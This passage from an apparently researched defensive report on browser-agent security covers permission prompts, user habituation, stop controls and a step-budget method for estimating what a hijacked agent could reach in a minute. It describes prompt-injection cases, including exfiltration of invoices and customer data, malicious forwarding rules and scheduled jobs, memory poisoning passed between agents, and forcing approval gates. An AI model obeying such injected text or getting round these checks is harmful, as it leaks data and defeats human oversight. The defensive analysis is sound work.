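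Having the user complete the step is safer than asking for permission, because the user has to look at the real page. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can similarly ask for simple approval or return control to a person who changes the details first, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

A page can also change while the user is deciding. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents and found that many acted on pages that had changed since the last capture. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement that loads late can cover the spot the agent is about to click. A hostile site can raise a price after the agent has checked it. The paper proposes watching the page for changes and checking it again immediately before the action, which shortens the gap between checking and acting from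 seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Waiting for approval lengthens that gap, so the software should make this check after the user clicks "Allow".

### What people approve

A permission prompt can describe an action accurately but omit what makes it harmful. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An injected instruction in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

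In their study, each participant made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
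| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

For the invoice request, the combined-effect statement said that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The additional gain from the statement is uncertain, because the statistical range included the possibility of no effect and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real users might do worse, since they rarely expect half of an agent's requests to be dangerous.

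A recorder outside the agent supplied the facts in the third and fourth prompts. This matters because a hijacked agent that writes its own request can describe a theft as routine work. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries and attacks that wear reviewers down with repeated requests.

Many current prompts explain much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites products that ask "Allow this action?" without any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

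### Habituation, and the case for fewer prompts

People also stop reading prompts they see often. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read them carefully.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a much larger test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But the decline during a session is hard to explain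 without some loss of attention.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a slower version of this among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The researchers don't claim to have proved the cause. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

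Supporters of confirmations reply that people can pay attention to a few prompts if those prompts are worth reading. Microsoft has told US officials that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Anthropic's data partly support this, since users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred a few confirmations during a task to a single one at the end, and finding mistakes early saved participants time.

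These results support showing users fewer prompts, but they give weaker support for relying on those prompts. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, not because they looked for an attack. A plan approved at the start of a task also can't include an instruction the agent hasn't read yet. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved the dangerous command more than 80% of the time. Confirmations are best kept for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a new supplier, and the prompt should show details taken from the request itself. A security team can also use Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a harmless fake request to see who approves it.

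### Rate limits, delays and undo periods

A rate limit caps how often an account can do something. If a payroll clerk rarely changes more than two bank accounts a day, the application could allow the agent three. An agent following the instruction to redirect the whole sales team's pay could then change at most three bank accounts a day.

A rate limit should count recipients and records as well as messages and requests, because one message can have 500 recipients and one export can contain every customer. The application or gateway should count by account, because an agent can easily get around a per-tab limit by opening more tabs. Rate limits are weak against theft of small secrets and any attack that needs only one action.

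Delays work better for single actions. Gmail's undo option holds an outgoing message for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a sender who has just noticed a typo but too short for an alert to reach somebody who isn't watching. A company could have its mail server hold the agent's messages to outside addresses for 15 minutes and send the clerk a list. The agent's account mustn't be able to release the messages or shorten the delay, and the list should go somewhere the agent can't delete it.

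A longer wait is reasonable for changes to bank details. The payroll system could wait two working days before applying a change, but text the employee as soon as it is requested, using the phone number held before the request. An employee who has switched banks will occasionally be paid into the old account, but the company can make urgent payments by hand.

Undo periods work for deletions and edits if the system keeps old versions. A hijacked agent may empty the deleted-items folder too, so an administrator should set a minimum retention period that the agent's account can't override. An undo period doesn't help once an outsider has read a confidential file.

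### A stop control that ends access

The stop button in an agent's panel ends the task, but the browser usually stays signed in, and any cookie the attacker has copied may still work. A full stop control has more to do:

1. Block the agent's machine at the firewall and drop its open connections. Blocking only new connections could let a transfer in progress finish.
2. Close the browser. If investigators will need evidence, suspend the virtual machine instead of deleting it. For a hosted browser, use the provider's command to end the session.
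3. Disable the agent's account and end its sessions, both at the identity provider and in each application that keeps its own.
4. Revoke the access tokens and application grants that the agent could use, and change any password it could have seen.

The first step comes first because the company controls it and it takes effect almost immediately, stopping the agent even while old tokens remain valid. The third and fourth steps deal with an attacker who is now using stolen access from another machine.

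One script should run all four steps from outside the agent's machine, and anyone who works with the agent should be able to start it without asking permission. If the agent has its own machine and account, a false alarm interrupts only one task. If the agent runs in the clerk's everyday browser, the script also locks the clerk out, which will make people hesitate to use it.

The script can also start automatically. Anthropic's coding agent returns to requiring user approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A gateway could use a similar rule to stop a browser agent after several refused requests, without waiting for anyone to read an alert. An attack that uses only permitted actions would not trigger this rule.

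### Changes that outlast the agent

Stopping the agent prevents new actions but doesn't undo the settings it has already changed. Lee told ITPro that attackers who exploit prompt injection can create forwarding rules and collect tokens without stealing a password. These keep working because they no longer depend on the agent or its session.

| Change | Why it continues | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
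| Mail forwarding rule | The mail server applies it to each new message, with nobody signed in | Deleting the rule and checking the mailbox's separate forwarding setting |
| Access grant to an outside application | The application has its own token, which may survive a password change | Revoking the grant in the user's account or the company directory |
| Scheduled job | A server starts it at the set time, often under a different account | Deleting the job and anything it has already created |
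| Shared folder | The outsider opens it from their own account | Removing the share, although downloaded copies remain |
| New login key or user account | The attacker signs in with a credential of their own | Deleting the key or account and ending its sessions |

A scheduled job can be the easiest of these to miss. If on Friday a hijacked agent schedules a customer report to go to an outside address every Monday, stopping the agent ten minutes later doesn't stop the first report from going out. Every system the agent used may show nothing unusual over the weekend.

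These changes are easier to prevent than to find. An administrator can block automatic forwarding to outside addresses, require approval before any new application can access company data, and deny the agent's account the right to create jobs, keys or users.

If the agent did have them, investigators should list everything its account changed, starting from when it first read the hostile page. That may be days before anyone noticed the attack, so the company has to keep its logs at least that long. Nobody should restore the agent's access until investigators have reviewed the whole list.

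## Working out what an injected instruction could reach within a minute

Before anyone uses a browser agent, a security team can list much of what investigators would find after a hijacking. The team assumes that the next page the agent reads takes it over, then works out what the agent could read, change or send in 60 seconds with no human response.

The minute is a planning convention, and a hijacked agent may carry on for hours. A current agent can take a dozen or so actions in a minute, which is too short a time for alerts and cancelled logins to help reliably. What an injected instruction could reach in that time therefore depends almost entirely on the access the team set up beforehand. A team that leaves agents running overnight should make the same assessment for eight hours.

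Borah recommends assuming that a browser agent has been hijacked, working out the worst it could do, and removing any access it doesn't need. The article has a short checklist but gives no method for working out the worst case.

### Published measures of blast radius

Several researchers have tried to measure blast radius, but they don't all define it the same way. The definition closest to the one-minute question uses a permission graph, which has a node for each user, program and resource, and a link wherever one can access another. *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), describes work that defines the impact scope of a user or program as every resource it can reach in such a graph.

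Shi's team also proposes a risk score for a single action:

R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

The three terms measure how sensitive the data are, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects spread. Because the score is the maximum of the three, an action that is disastrous in one respect scores high even if it is harmless in the other two. The score excludes likelihood by design. The values in the survey's case studies seem to be assigned by judgement, so two teams could score the same action differently.

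In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured blast radius through experimental attacks on data agents, which answer questions by querying a company's databases and running code. They graded each hijacking by the furthest level that any unauthorised effect reached.

| Level | What the attack affected |
|---|---|
| BR0 | Nothing |
| BR1 | One response |
| BR2 | The rest of the session, through the agent's plan or memory |
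| BR3 | The container or sandbox the agent runs in |
| BR4 | The host machine, the network, or files outside the agent's workspace |

Four open-source systems each went through 150 hijacking tests. Between 59% and 77% of the tests had no effect. DB-GPT, which runs code in a Docker container, reached BR3 in 11.3% of tests and never reached BR4. The other three all reached BR4 at least occasionally. DataInterpreter did so most often, in 9.3% of tests, even though it often failed to connect to the database. Some BR4 attacks left scheduled jobs that kept repeating the attacker's action.

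The BR scale is good for judging a sandbox, but it is a poor measure of how much data an attacker gets. An agent that reveals one customer's record in a response and an agent that reveals a thousand could both score BR1.

Other measures grade the harm an attack does. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* scores unauthorised actions by the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effects spread and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same 20% attack success rate, but one did 89 times as much damage as the other by this measure. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) also objects to recording only whether an attack succeeded, and uses a seven-level scale based on whether the agent's action was reversible, whether it affected another party and whether it gave the agent more privileges.

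"Blast radius" has more than one meaning, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. *CARI* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses it to mean the share of victims' agents that one attacker compromises. That share is useful, but it doesn't measure what any one of those agents could reach.

### Searching for harmful paths

Some security teams already look for dangerous combinations of access. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a series of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out. Each action can be normal on its own. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, calls toxic flow analysis promising but still in its early stages.

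Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, automated a similar search at Meta. They had a model list what each of an agent's tools needs before it can run and what it changes when it runs. They then linked two tools wherever one's effect could supply something the other needed. For example, creating a document supplies the document that a sharing tool needs. Reading a document doesn't supply permission to share it, so the reading tool isn't linked to the sharing tool. The system starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm, traces links backwards to find a path, then tests the path on an agent.

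In a simulated set of 30 services with 914 tools, 7.6% to 31.6% of the scenarios built this way led to harm, depending on the model. The average was 19.2%, compared with 10.5% for an earlier method that asks a model to propose harmful combinations. A link only means that one action helps make another possible, so most paths in such a graph fail when tried.

None of these methods has a time limit. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) limits the number of steps and tool calls an agent may use, but it tests ordinary mistakes such as invalid inputs, not attacks. The procedure below adds a time limit to a graph of what the agent can reach. The step budget and the rules for counting gates are new and not based on any standard, and nobody has validated them against real attacks.

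### The procedure

1. List the agent's access: live sessions, reachable hosts, files and outbound routes.
2. Draw a graph whose links are moves the agent can make, such as opening a site, exporting a table or sending a message.
3. Give each link a cost in steps, and note any gate the move has to pass.
4. Work out the step budget. If a step takes s seconds, the agent has 60/s steps, rounded down.
5. Find the most harmful combination of moves that fits the budget and passes the gates.

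The list should be based on the actual state of the browser and network, because the task description leaves out most of what the agent can access. Sessions include every application that single sign-on would open without a password. Hosts include any whose internal pages loaded during the isolation tests. McKerchar recommends keeping a register of each agent's tools, the credentials it can reach, its sandbox settings and the connections it needs, which would supply much of the list.

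Files need particular care because agents often go outside the folder they are supposed to work in. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and 42% of them included harm outside the project folder, to system files, users' files or secrets such as passwords.

The list should also include whatever is already in the agent's conversation and memory. If the agent read a payslip ten minutes ago, an attacker can skip finding it and have the agent send it out in one step.

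Each node in the graph is a situation, such as "the customer file is in the agent's download folder" or "the customer file is outside the company". This makes the order of moves clear, since an agent can't send a file it hasn't exported. It is easiest to work backwards, as Jung's team did. The analyst starts with a situation the company wants to avoid, identifies the moves that could lead directly to it, and keeps tracing back until reaching something the agent can do now.

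A path fits if its moves take no more than a minute in total. Two paths may each fit within the minute but not together, so the team has to compare combinations. If two paths begin with the same move, such as opening the mailbox, the team counts the time for that move only once. With a dozen or so nodes, the team can do this on a whiteboard.

Deciding which combination is most harmful takes judgement. The maximum rule from Shi's survey is a sensible guide, because one irreversible leak of medical records is worse than several minor nuisances. If the team can't agree whether a leak or a deletion is worse, it should record both.

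Someone can count the steps in each move by carrying it out by hand. They should take the shortest route, since an attacker who knows the application may send the agent straight to the export page instead of through three menus.

### Which gates count as closed

A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. The one-minute question covers only what can happen before a human responds, so a gate that needs a person's approval counts as closed. A gate that relies on another model's check counts as possibly open because the model can be wrong.

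| Gate | How to count it |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule outside the agent's control, such as a gateway that refuses exports | Closed, once a test has confirmed it |
| Approval by a person on a separate device | Closed for the minute |
| Approval by a button that the agent can click or a setting it can change | Open |
| A check by a model, such as a critic or classifier | Possibly open |

The third row covers approvals that are meant to require a person but don't. Borah describes an attack on Anthropic's Chrome extension that sent repeated approvals until the software accepted one, then altered the page so that the agent misread what it was approving. Borah says an approval step that a program can satisfy provides logging rather than control.

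*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for treating fixed rules and models differently. The study ran 240 attacks, hidden in tickets, logs and similar text, against agents that manage computer networks. With no defence, 82.5% of the attacks led to an unsafe action. When a second model judged each proposed action without seeing the attacker's text, 10% still led to one.

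A fixed check against the company's approval records let through none of the 240, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%. It also allowed all the approved changes, whereas a blanket ban on configuration changes blocked them. These results come from three small models that each chose a single action, and they assume that the attacker can't alter the approval records. A stronger model might judge better than the one tested, but a gate that relies on its judgment would still count as possibly open.

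The team should work out the answer twice, once treating every possibly open gate as open and once treating them all as closed. The first result is the answer to what an injected instruction could reach within a minute. Comparing the two shows how much depends on those models being right.

The exercise is also worth repeating on the assumption that a person approves the agent's requests. At 5 seconds a step, and with the median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds from the approval study described earlier, an attack that takes six steps and one approval would finish in 46 to 69 seconds. An attack can therefore be approved and finish within the minute if somebody is watching and clicks "Allow" quickly.

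### Bulk actions and changes that last

The number of steps in a path is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Exporting a customer database may take three steps whether it holds 50 customers or 5 million. For each path that fits within a minute, the team should record the largest number of records, recipients or payments that one step can affect.

The team should also note anything that continues after the minute ends, such as forwarding rules and scheduled jobs. The agent's memory can carry an injected instruction into later sessions. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session.

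In a case described in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), a tampered message told one agent to send emails without asking the user, and that agent passed the instruction to another. The second agent mistook it for the user's preference and saved it in long-term memory, where it later triggered an email. A security team that looked only at what the second agent sent in the first minute might have found nothing wrong.

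### A worked example

Suppose a browser agent helps a company's support staff answer tickets. Anyone can file a ticket, and an attacker files one with a hidden instruction. The agent takes 5 seconds a step, which is close to the speed of current agents, so it can take 60/5 = 12 steps in a minute. All the numbers here are illustrative assumptions.

| Move | Steps |
|---|---|
| Open and read a signed-in site, a record or an internal page | 2 |
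| Export data in bulk | 3 |
| Send data out | 1 |
| Make a lasting settings change | 3 |

The company is considering three arrangements. In the first, the agent works in the employee's everyday browser profile, which is signed in to the ticket tool, the customer database and email. In the second, it uses a dedicated profile on the same workstation, signed in only to the ticket tool and the database. In the third, it works in a hosted browser that can reach only the ticket tool, using an account that can read customer records one at a time and reply to tickets. No gate blocks the moves in the table below, except where the account can write only drafts.

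| Arrangement | Path | Steps | Bulk action? | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's profile | Open the database, export the customers, send the file out | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | Yes | Nobody can recall the file |
| Employee's profile | Open the mailbox, add a forwarding rule | 2 + 3 = 5 | Yes, if it forwards all new mail | The rule works until somebody deletes it |
| Dedicated profile | Open the database, export the customers, send the file out | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | Yes | Nobody can recall the file |
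| Dedicated profile | Read an unprotected internal page, send its text out | 2 + 1 = 3 | No | Nobody can recall the text |
| Hosted browser, restricted account | Read a record, put it in a reply the customer can see | 2 + 1 = 3 per record | No | Nobody can recall the record |
| Hosted browser, drafts only | Read a record, put it in a draft | No leak within the minute | No | The draft waits for an employee |

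In the employee's profile, the export and the forwarding rule together take 11 steps, so the attacker can do both. The rule may be worse than the export, because it can forward password-reset messages to the attacker for weeks.

The dedicated profile was worth setting up because it isn't signed in to the mailbox, so an injected instruction can no longer create a forwarding rule. Within the minute, the instruction could still export the customer database, and it could also open an internal page because the workstation is still on the company network. Together these take 9 steps, which leaves enough steps to open a second internal page.

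Taking away the agent's right to export would do more. The agent would then have to open records one at a time, at 2 steps each. In 11 steps, it could open five records and use the last step to send them, instead of leaking the whole database. This assumes that the database doesn't show many records on one page. If a search result lists 100 customers with their addresses, the agent could leak all 100 after reading that page.

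In the hosted browser case, the attacker filed the ticket as a customer and can read the agent's replies. Reading a record takes 2 steps and replying takes 1, so if the agent replies after each record, it leaks 12/3 = 4 records in 12 steps. If the instruction has it read several records first and put them all in one reply, five records take 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 steps. Counting steps for each path separately makes this saving easy to miss, so the procedure looks for the best combination.

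If the account can only write drafts, this route leaks no records within the minute, because an employee has to send the reply. It is still worth recording as a delayed route, because an employee rushing through a hundred drafts may send another customer's address to the attacker without noticing. The ticket tool could prevent this by refusing to put one customer's record in another customer's reply.

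### Changing the speed

The 5 seconds is only an estimate, so the team should see how the answer changes with faster and slower agents.

| Seconds per step | Steps | Employee's profile | Dedicated profile | Restricted account: records leaked, one per reply | Restricted account: records leaked, all in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | Neither the export nor the rule | One internal page | 1 | 1 |
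| 10 | 6 | The export or the rule | The export or two internal pages | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | Both | The export and two internal pages | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | Both, with 19 steps left | The export and eight internal pages | 10 | 14 |

At 15 seconds a step, the forwarding rule would take 75 seconds and the export 90. Both exceed the one-minute limit, so the employee's profile looks much safer than it is, because very few companies would stop the agent in the extra 15 to 30 seconds. The team should therefore record how long each path takes as well as whether it fits within a minute, and give a path that takes 61 seconds nearly the same attention as one that takes 59.

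The agent's speed makes less difference in the last two columns, where the choice of account matters more than measuring that speed precisely. Even at 2 seconds a step, an agent using the restricted account leaks only 14 records, while an agent in either of the other profiles can export the whole database at 10 seconds a step.

With m parallel tabs working at full speed, the agent can take m times as many steps in total, but each tab is still limited to 60/s steps a minute, where s is the number of seconds per step. At 10 seconds a step, one tab can complete either the export or the forwarding rule. Two tabs can complete both, because neither task depends on the other.

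Scripts can make the step budget almost meaningless. Shi and colleagues reconstruct a December 2025 incident in which an agent on the Doubao AI phone reportedly got users' accounts frozen by tapping too fast during ticket sales. In their reconstruction, the agent taps every 50 milliseconds, or 1,200 times a minute.

If an agent can run code in a page, the team should count everything it has permission to do on that site as one step. The restricted account could then leak as many records as the ticket tool will serve in a minute. Limiting the ticket tool to 20 records an hour would cap that minute's loss at 20, however fast the agent works.

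### What the graph leaves out

Some moves take few steps but require waiting. An agent that requests a password reset may need only four more steps to take over the account, but the email might take 40 seconds to arrive. If the team measures paths in seconds, it can include these waits. It should also add a node for every account that the agent could recover through a mailbox it can read.

The graph also won't show features that nobody knows about. *AgentFlow* (2026) suggests how hard it is to map an agent's access completely, even with the source code. This tool for analysing agent programs searched 5,399 projects for paths from a prompt to a risky action and found them in 238. The most common risk was sending data outside. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and found that 73 were real. The tool also missed some paths, mainly because developers had connected their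 agents' tools in unusual ways.

A business application with hundreds of settings pages is probably harder to map, since the customer can't read its code. An administrator may not know that the application can automatically email a report to an outside address. The vendor's list of permissions for the agent's role is a better starting point than the administrator's memory, and someone who uses the application every day may know about features the administrator doesn't.

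Other people and agents can spread the harm. *Airlock* (2026) studies systems in which several agents share memory, including a smart-home service where a bad schedule entry got into an assistant's memory and could affect its commands to a lamp. Stopping the agent that made the mistake did not address what the others had already read. If another agent reads the support agent's notes, the graph should link to that agent and to everything it can do.

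A graph of the agent's moves also leaves out browser exploits. To cover these, the team should draw a second graph that starts with the attacker in control of the machine and ignores every limit inside the browser. Harm from misleading the user needs a different kind of review, because the agent can cause it without making a forbidden move. For example, it could give an employee a false bank account number, and the employee might send money to that account.

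### Checking the graph with decoy data

The team can use decoy data to test the graph's predictions without exposing anything real. A decoy can be a made-up customer, an internal page with a unique phrase, or a canary token, which is a fake credential or link that sends an alert when somebody uses it. McKerchar suggests watching outgoing traffic for such tokens and blocking any that appear where they shouldn't.

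For the support agent, a test could go as follows:

1. Copy the arrangement with test accounts that have the same roles as the real ones. Fill the accounts with invented records, and remove any connection to live data, email or payments.
2. Put a different marker in each place the graph says the agent can reach. If a marker turns up elsewhere, the team will know where it came from.
3. Set up a collector, a web page the company controls that only logs what it receives.
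4. File a test ticket with a harmless injection, such as an instruction to copy the invented customer's reference number to the collector.
5. Start the clock when the agent first reads the ticket. Record every step, the time each marker leaves, and when the first alert reaches a person.
6. Delete the accounts, rules and files that the test created, then check that they are gone.

The owners of every system involved, including any outside supplier, should agree to the test. The injection shouldn't tell the agent to "export all customers" on a live system, even if the file would go only to the company's own collector. The agent could send real records to the model's developer along the way, and a mistake in the collector's address could send them to a stranger.

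If the agent ignores the injection, the team knows that this wording failed once, but not whether the agent could have exported the database. To find out, the team should run the same actions from a script, or openly tell the agent to perform them, as though the attack had already worked. Meng's team tested CELLMATE this way.

Some moves in the graph will fail, perhaps because an export needs a permission the test account lacks. Jung and colleagues correct the blocked move's requirements and search for another way to meet them. A security team should do the same before deleting the move from the graph, because the agent may be able to get the permission another way. If a marker leaves by a route that isn't in the graph, the team should add the route and look for similar ones in other applications.

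Not finding a marker in the logs is weaker evidence than finding one, because a hijacked agent could translate a phrase, encode it or leak only half of it, and a filter that looks for the exact text would miss it. Canary credentials are better because they raise an alert when somebody tries to use them, however they were leaked. But an attacker may never use them, so the team should also check the agent's record of what it sent.

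The team should repeat the test after any change to the agent or to the applications it uses, because even a routine update to the ticket tool may add an export button.

### Keeping reach separate from likelihood

The one-minute question is about reach, which is what the agent could do if an attack worked. This is separate from likelihood, the chance that an attack will work. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agents, notes that whether an injection succeeds depends on how the agent interprets the text and on the controls around it. A company can change either of these without changing the other.

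*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a system that works out which tools a task needs and treats any others as suspicious. In one example, the user's task concerned a code repository, but an attacker wanted the agent to install a login key on the machine. The attacker put the injection in four places at once, which made the agent more likely to follow it. The system still caught the attack because installing the key required file tools that were not on the list for the task.

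If the support agent used a model more resistant to injected instructions, the customer export would still be six steps away. Removing the agent's permission to export would eliminate that path, although the agent would be just as easy to fool.

Many companies rate a risk by multiplying the chance of an event by the size of the loss. A 0.01% chance of leaking 100,000 records then rates the same as a certainty of leaking 10, since both give an expected loss of 10 records, but the company might not survive the larger leak. The chance is also much harder to estimate than the number of records. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, so an estimate from last winter could already be too low.

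Likelihood is still useful for deciding what to fix first. If two paths would do about the same harm, the team should fix the one that starts in a public ticket form before the one that needs access to a locked wiki. It can then look for a single change that blocks several paths. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a system that takes this approach in authorised tests of company networks, mapping the routes from a starting point to a valuable target and identifying where to cut them.

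In the worked example, removing the export right blocks the worst path in two of the three arrangements and probably takes an administrator a few minutes. Moving the agent to a hosted browser takes longer, but it also puts the internal pages and the mailbox out of the agent's reach. If the company can't do that before the agent's first day, it can at least remove the export right that morning.

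## Whether organisations should block, isolate or allow browser agents

The support company could also decide not to use a browser agent. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, recommended this to companies in general in its December 2025 note *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Security specialists who expect agents to be hijacked would let the company use one, but with much less access. Google would run the agent in the employee's own browser, under the company's management.

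### Gartner's advice to block

In a Gartner note, Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, they define an AI browser as one with a sidebar that can summarise the page the user is viewing and an agent that can complete tasks on websites, including sites that require a login.

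Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's concerns besides prompt injection, including agents that book the wrong flights, company data sent to the cloud service running the model, and employees who get the agent to complete their security training. None of these requires an attacker, so a model that resisted every injection still wouldn't satisfy Gartner. The analysts expect some of the risk to remain, and say that organisations with a low tolerance for it may have to block AI browsers for longer.

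Xu repeated the advice in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, and set conditions for organisations that run a pilot anyway:

- Review the security of the cloud service behind the browser, and block installation if it fails.
- Choose users who understand AI well, and give them only low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications.
- Have users watch the agent and stop it if it behaves oddly.
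- Turn off data retention, and have users regularly delete stored histories and memories.
- Decide deliberately whether the agent may connect to company email.

Xu also advises experimenting only with tools the organisation already trusts. Microsoft Edge, for example, would suit a company that keeps its sensitive data in Microsoft 365.

These conditions are sensible but need tightening. The limit on sensitive data should apply to every session the browser holds, whatever the task. Watching the agent helps more with slow mistakes than with a fast attack. Keeping to reputable sites isn't enough either, because in an attack called HashJack, the security company Cato Networks put instructions for the agent in a legitimate site's web address. Trust in Microsoft may settle where a company's data can be stored, but it doesn't rule out attacks on the browser, since Zenity's researchers attacked Edge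 too.

Xu says to pilot the technology when it becomes more secure and reliable, but doesn't say how a company would know when it has. A company that follows this advice should choose its own test in advance, such as a trial with planted prompt injections and decoy data. Otherwise it could end up adopting an agent because somebody senior wants one, without evidence that the technology has improved enough.

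Gartner does not appear to have changed its position. Xu's *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (2026), a Japanese version of the article, dates the text to January 2026. Gartner has since published a market guide to secure enterprise browsers, which companies manage centrally. It expects 25% of organisations to use one alongside their remote-access tools by 2028, up from about 10% today, according to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026). That forecast is consistent with blocking agents, since a company can use a managed browser to do so. Palo Alto Networks and Google both sell such browsers. Google also offers free copies of the guide, which names it as a representative vendor, according to Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026).

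Gartner sells research and advice. It doesn't lose anything when a client's employees go on doing by hand what an agent could have done.

### Whether a ban holds

Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable long-term strategies". He would instead assess the AI service behind each browser. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* criticises bans more harshly, arguing that employees will find ways around them and that agents are already part of Microsoft 365, Slack and other products that a company can't realistically prohibit. It adds that pasting a confidential document into a chatbot leaks as much as a browser's sidebar would.

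Comparing the use of a browser agent to pasting text into a chatbot is fair for data leaks but poor for hijacking, because an ordinary chatbot in another tab can't press "Save" in the payroll system. A company can also keep agents out of payroll without banning other software such as Microsoft Word.

Critics of bans offer little evidence that bans push people onto unmanaged tools. Security Boulevard appeals to the history of corporate IT without giving any figures, then recommends a list of AI security products. Leland (2026), who works for the enterprise browser vendor Island, warns in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line* about shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. The Irish NCSC's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) is more persuasive evidence that such use exists, because a government agency has no product to sell. It tells public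 bodies to set policies for AI, including tools that staff already use informally. But informal use where there is no policy doesn't show that bans increase it.

A company can collect better evidence itself. Before the ban, it can count the machines that have agent extensions installed or contact agent services, then count again a month later. Starting the ban later in one department would give the company a comparison group. These counts miss personal devices, but the sign-in logs of the company's own applications should show any increase in logins from devices it doesn't manage.

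Banning browser agents may lead employees to use them on personal laptops, which the company can't inspect. An employee who plans a holiday this way poses little risk to the company, but one who signs in to company email gives the agent access to a mailbox that the company can't protect. A ban therefore works much better if company applications accept logins only from managed devices.

### How Atlas outlived its name

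ChatGPT Atlas, one of the two browsers that Xu's article names, no longer exists. OpenAI launched it on 21 October 2025 (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported the closure on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI's notice gave 9 August as the date the browser would stop working, about nine and a half months after its launch.

The agent continued under other names. OpenAI moved its browser features into the ChatGPT desktop app and directs people who want help inside Chrome to an extension or sidebar. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, it also introduced ChatGPT Work, which can run on the user's machine or on OpenAI's servers, where it keeps working whatever state the user's PC is in.

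A rule that blocks a program called Atlas would not stop any of these. A useful ban has to cover extensions, desktop apps and web services, and someone has to keep its list up to date. Even then, an employee could start a task on OpenAI's servers from a phone, and none of the traffic would cross the company's network. The company could stop the agent only at the login to the company's own applications.

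OpenAI told administrators to find out who was using Atlas and warned that the discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates. It also promised a way to export cookies where available. Exported cookie files can contain live sessions, so administrators removing Atlas should delete those files and end the sessions.

### What isolation costs

McKerchar argues for isolation by comparing AI models to computers infected with malware. About a decade ago, security teams stopped trying to prevent every infection and focused on dividing networks and limiting privileges, so that one infected computer couldn't do too much damage. McKerchar wants them to make the same change for language models, and calls credentials the "crown jewels" that need the most protection.

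This argument doesn't depend on any developer's attack success rate, which is a considerable strength. Its supporters have a commercial interest in it, since Sophos, which published the article, sells security products and Trail of Bits sells security reviews. But some of the best measures cost nothing, such as removing an account's right to export data.

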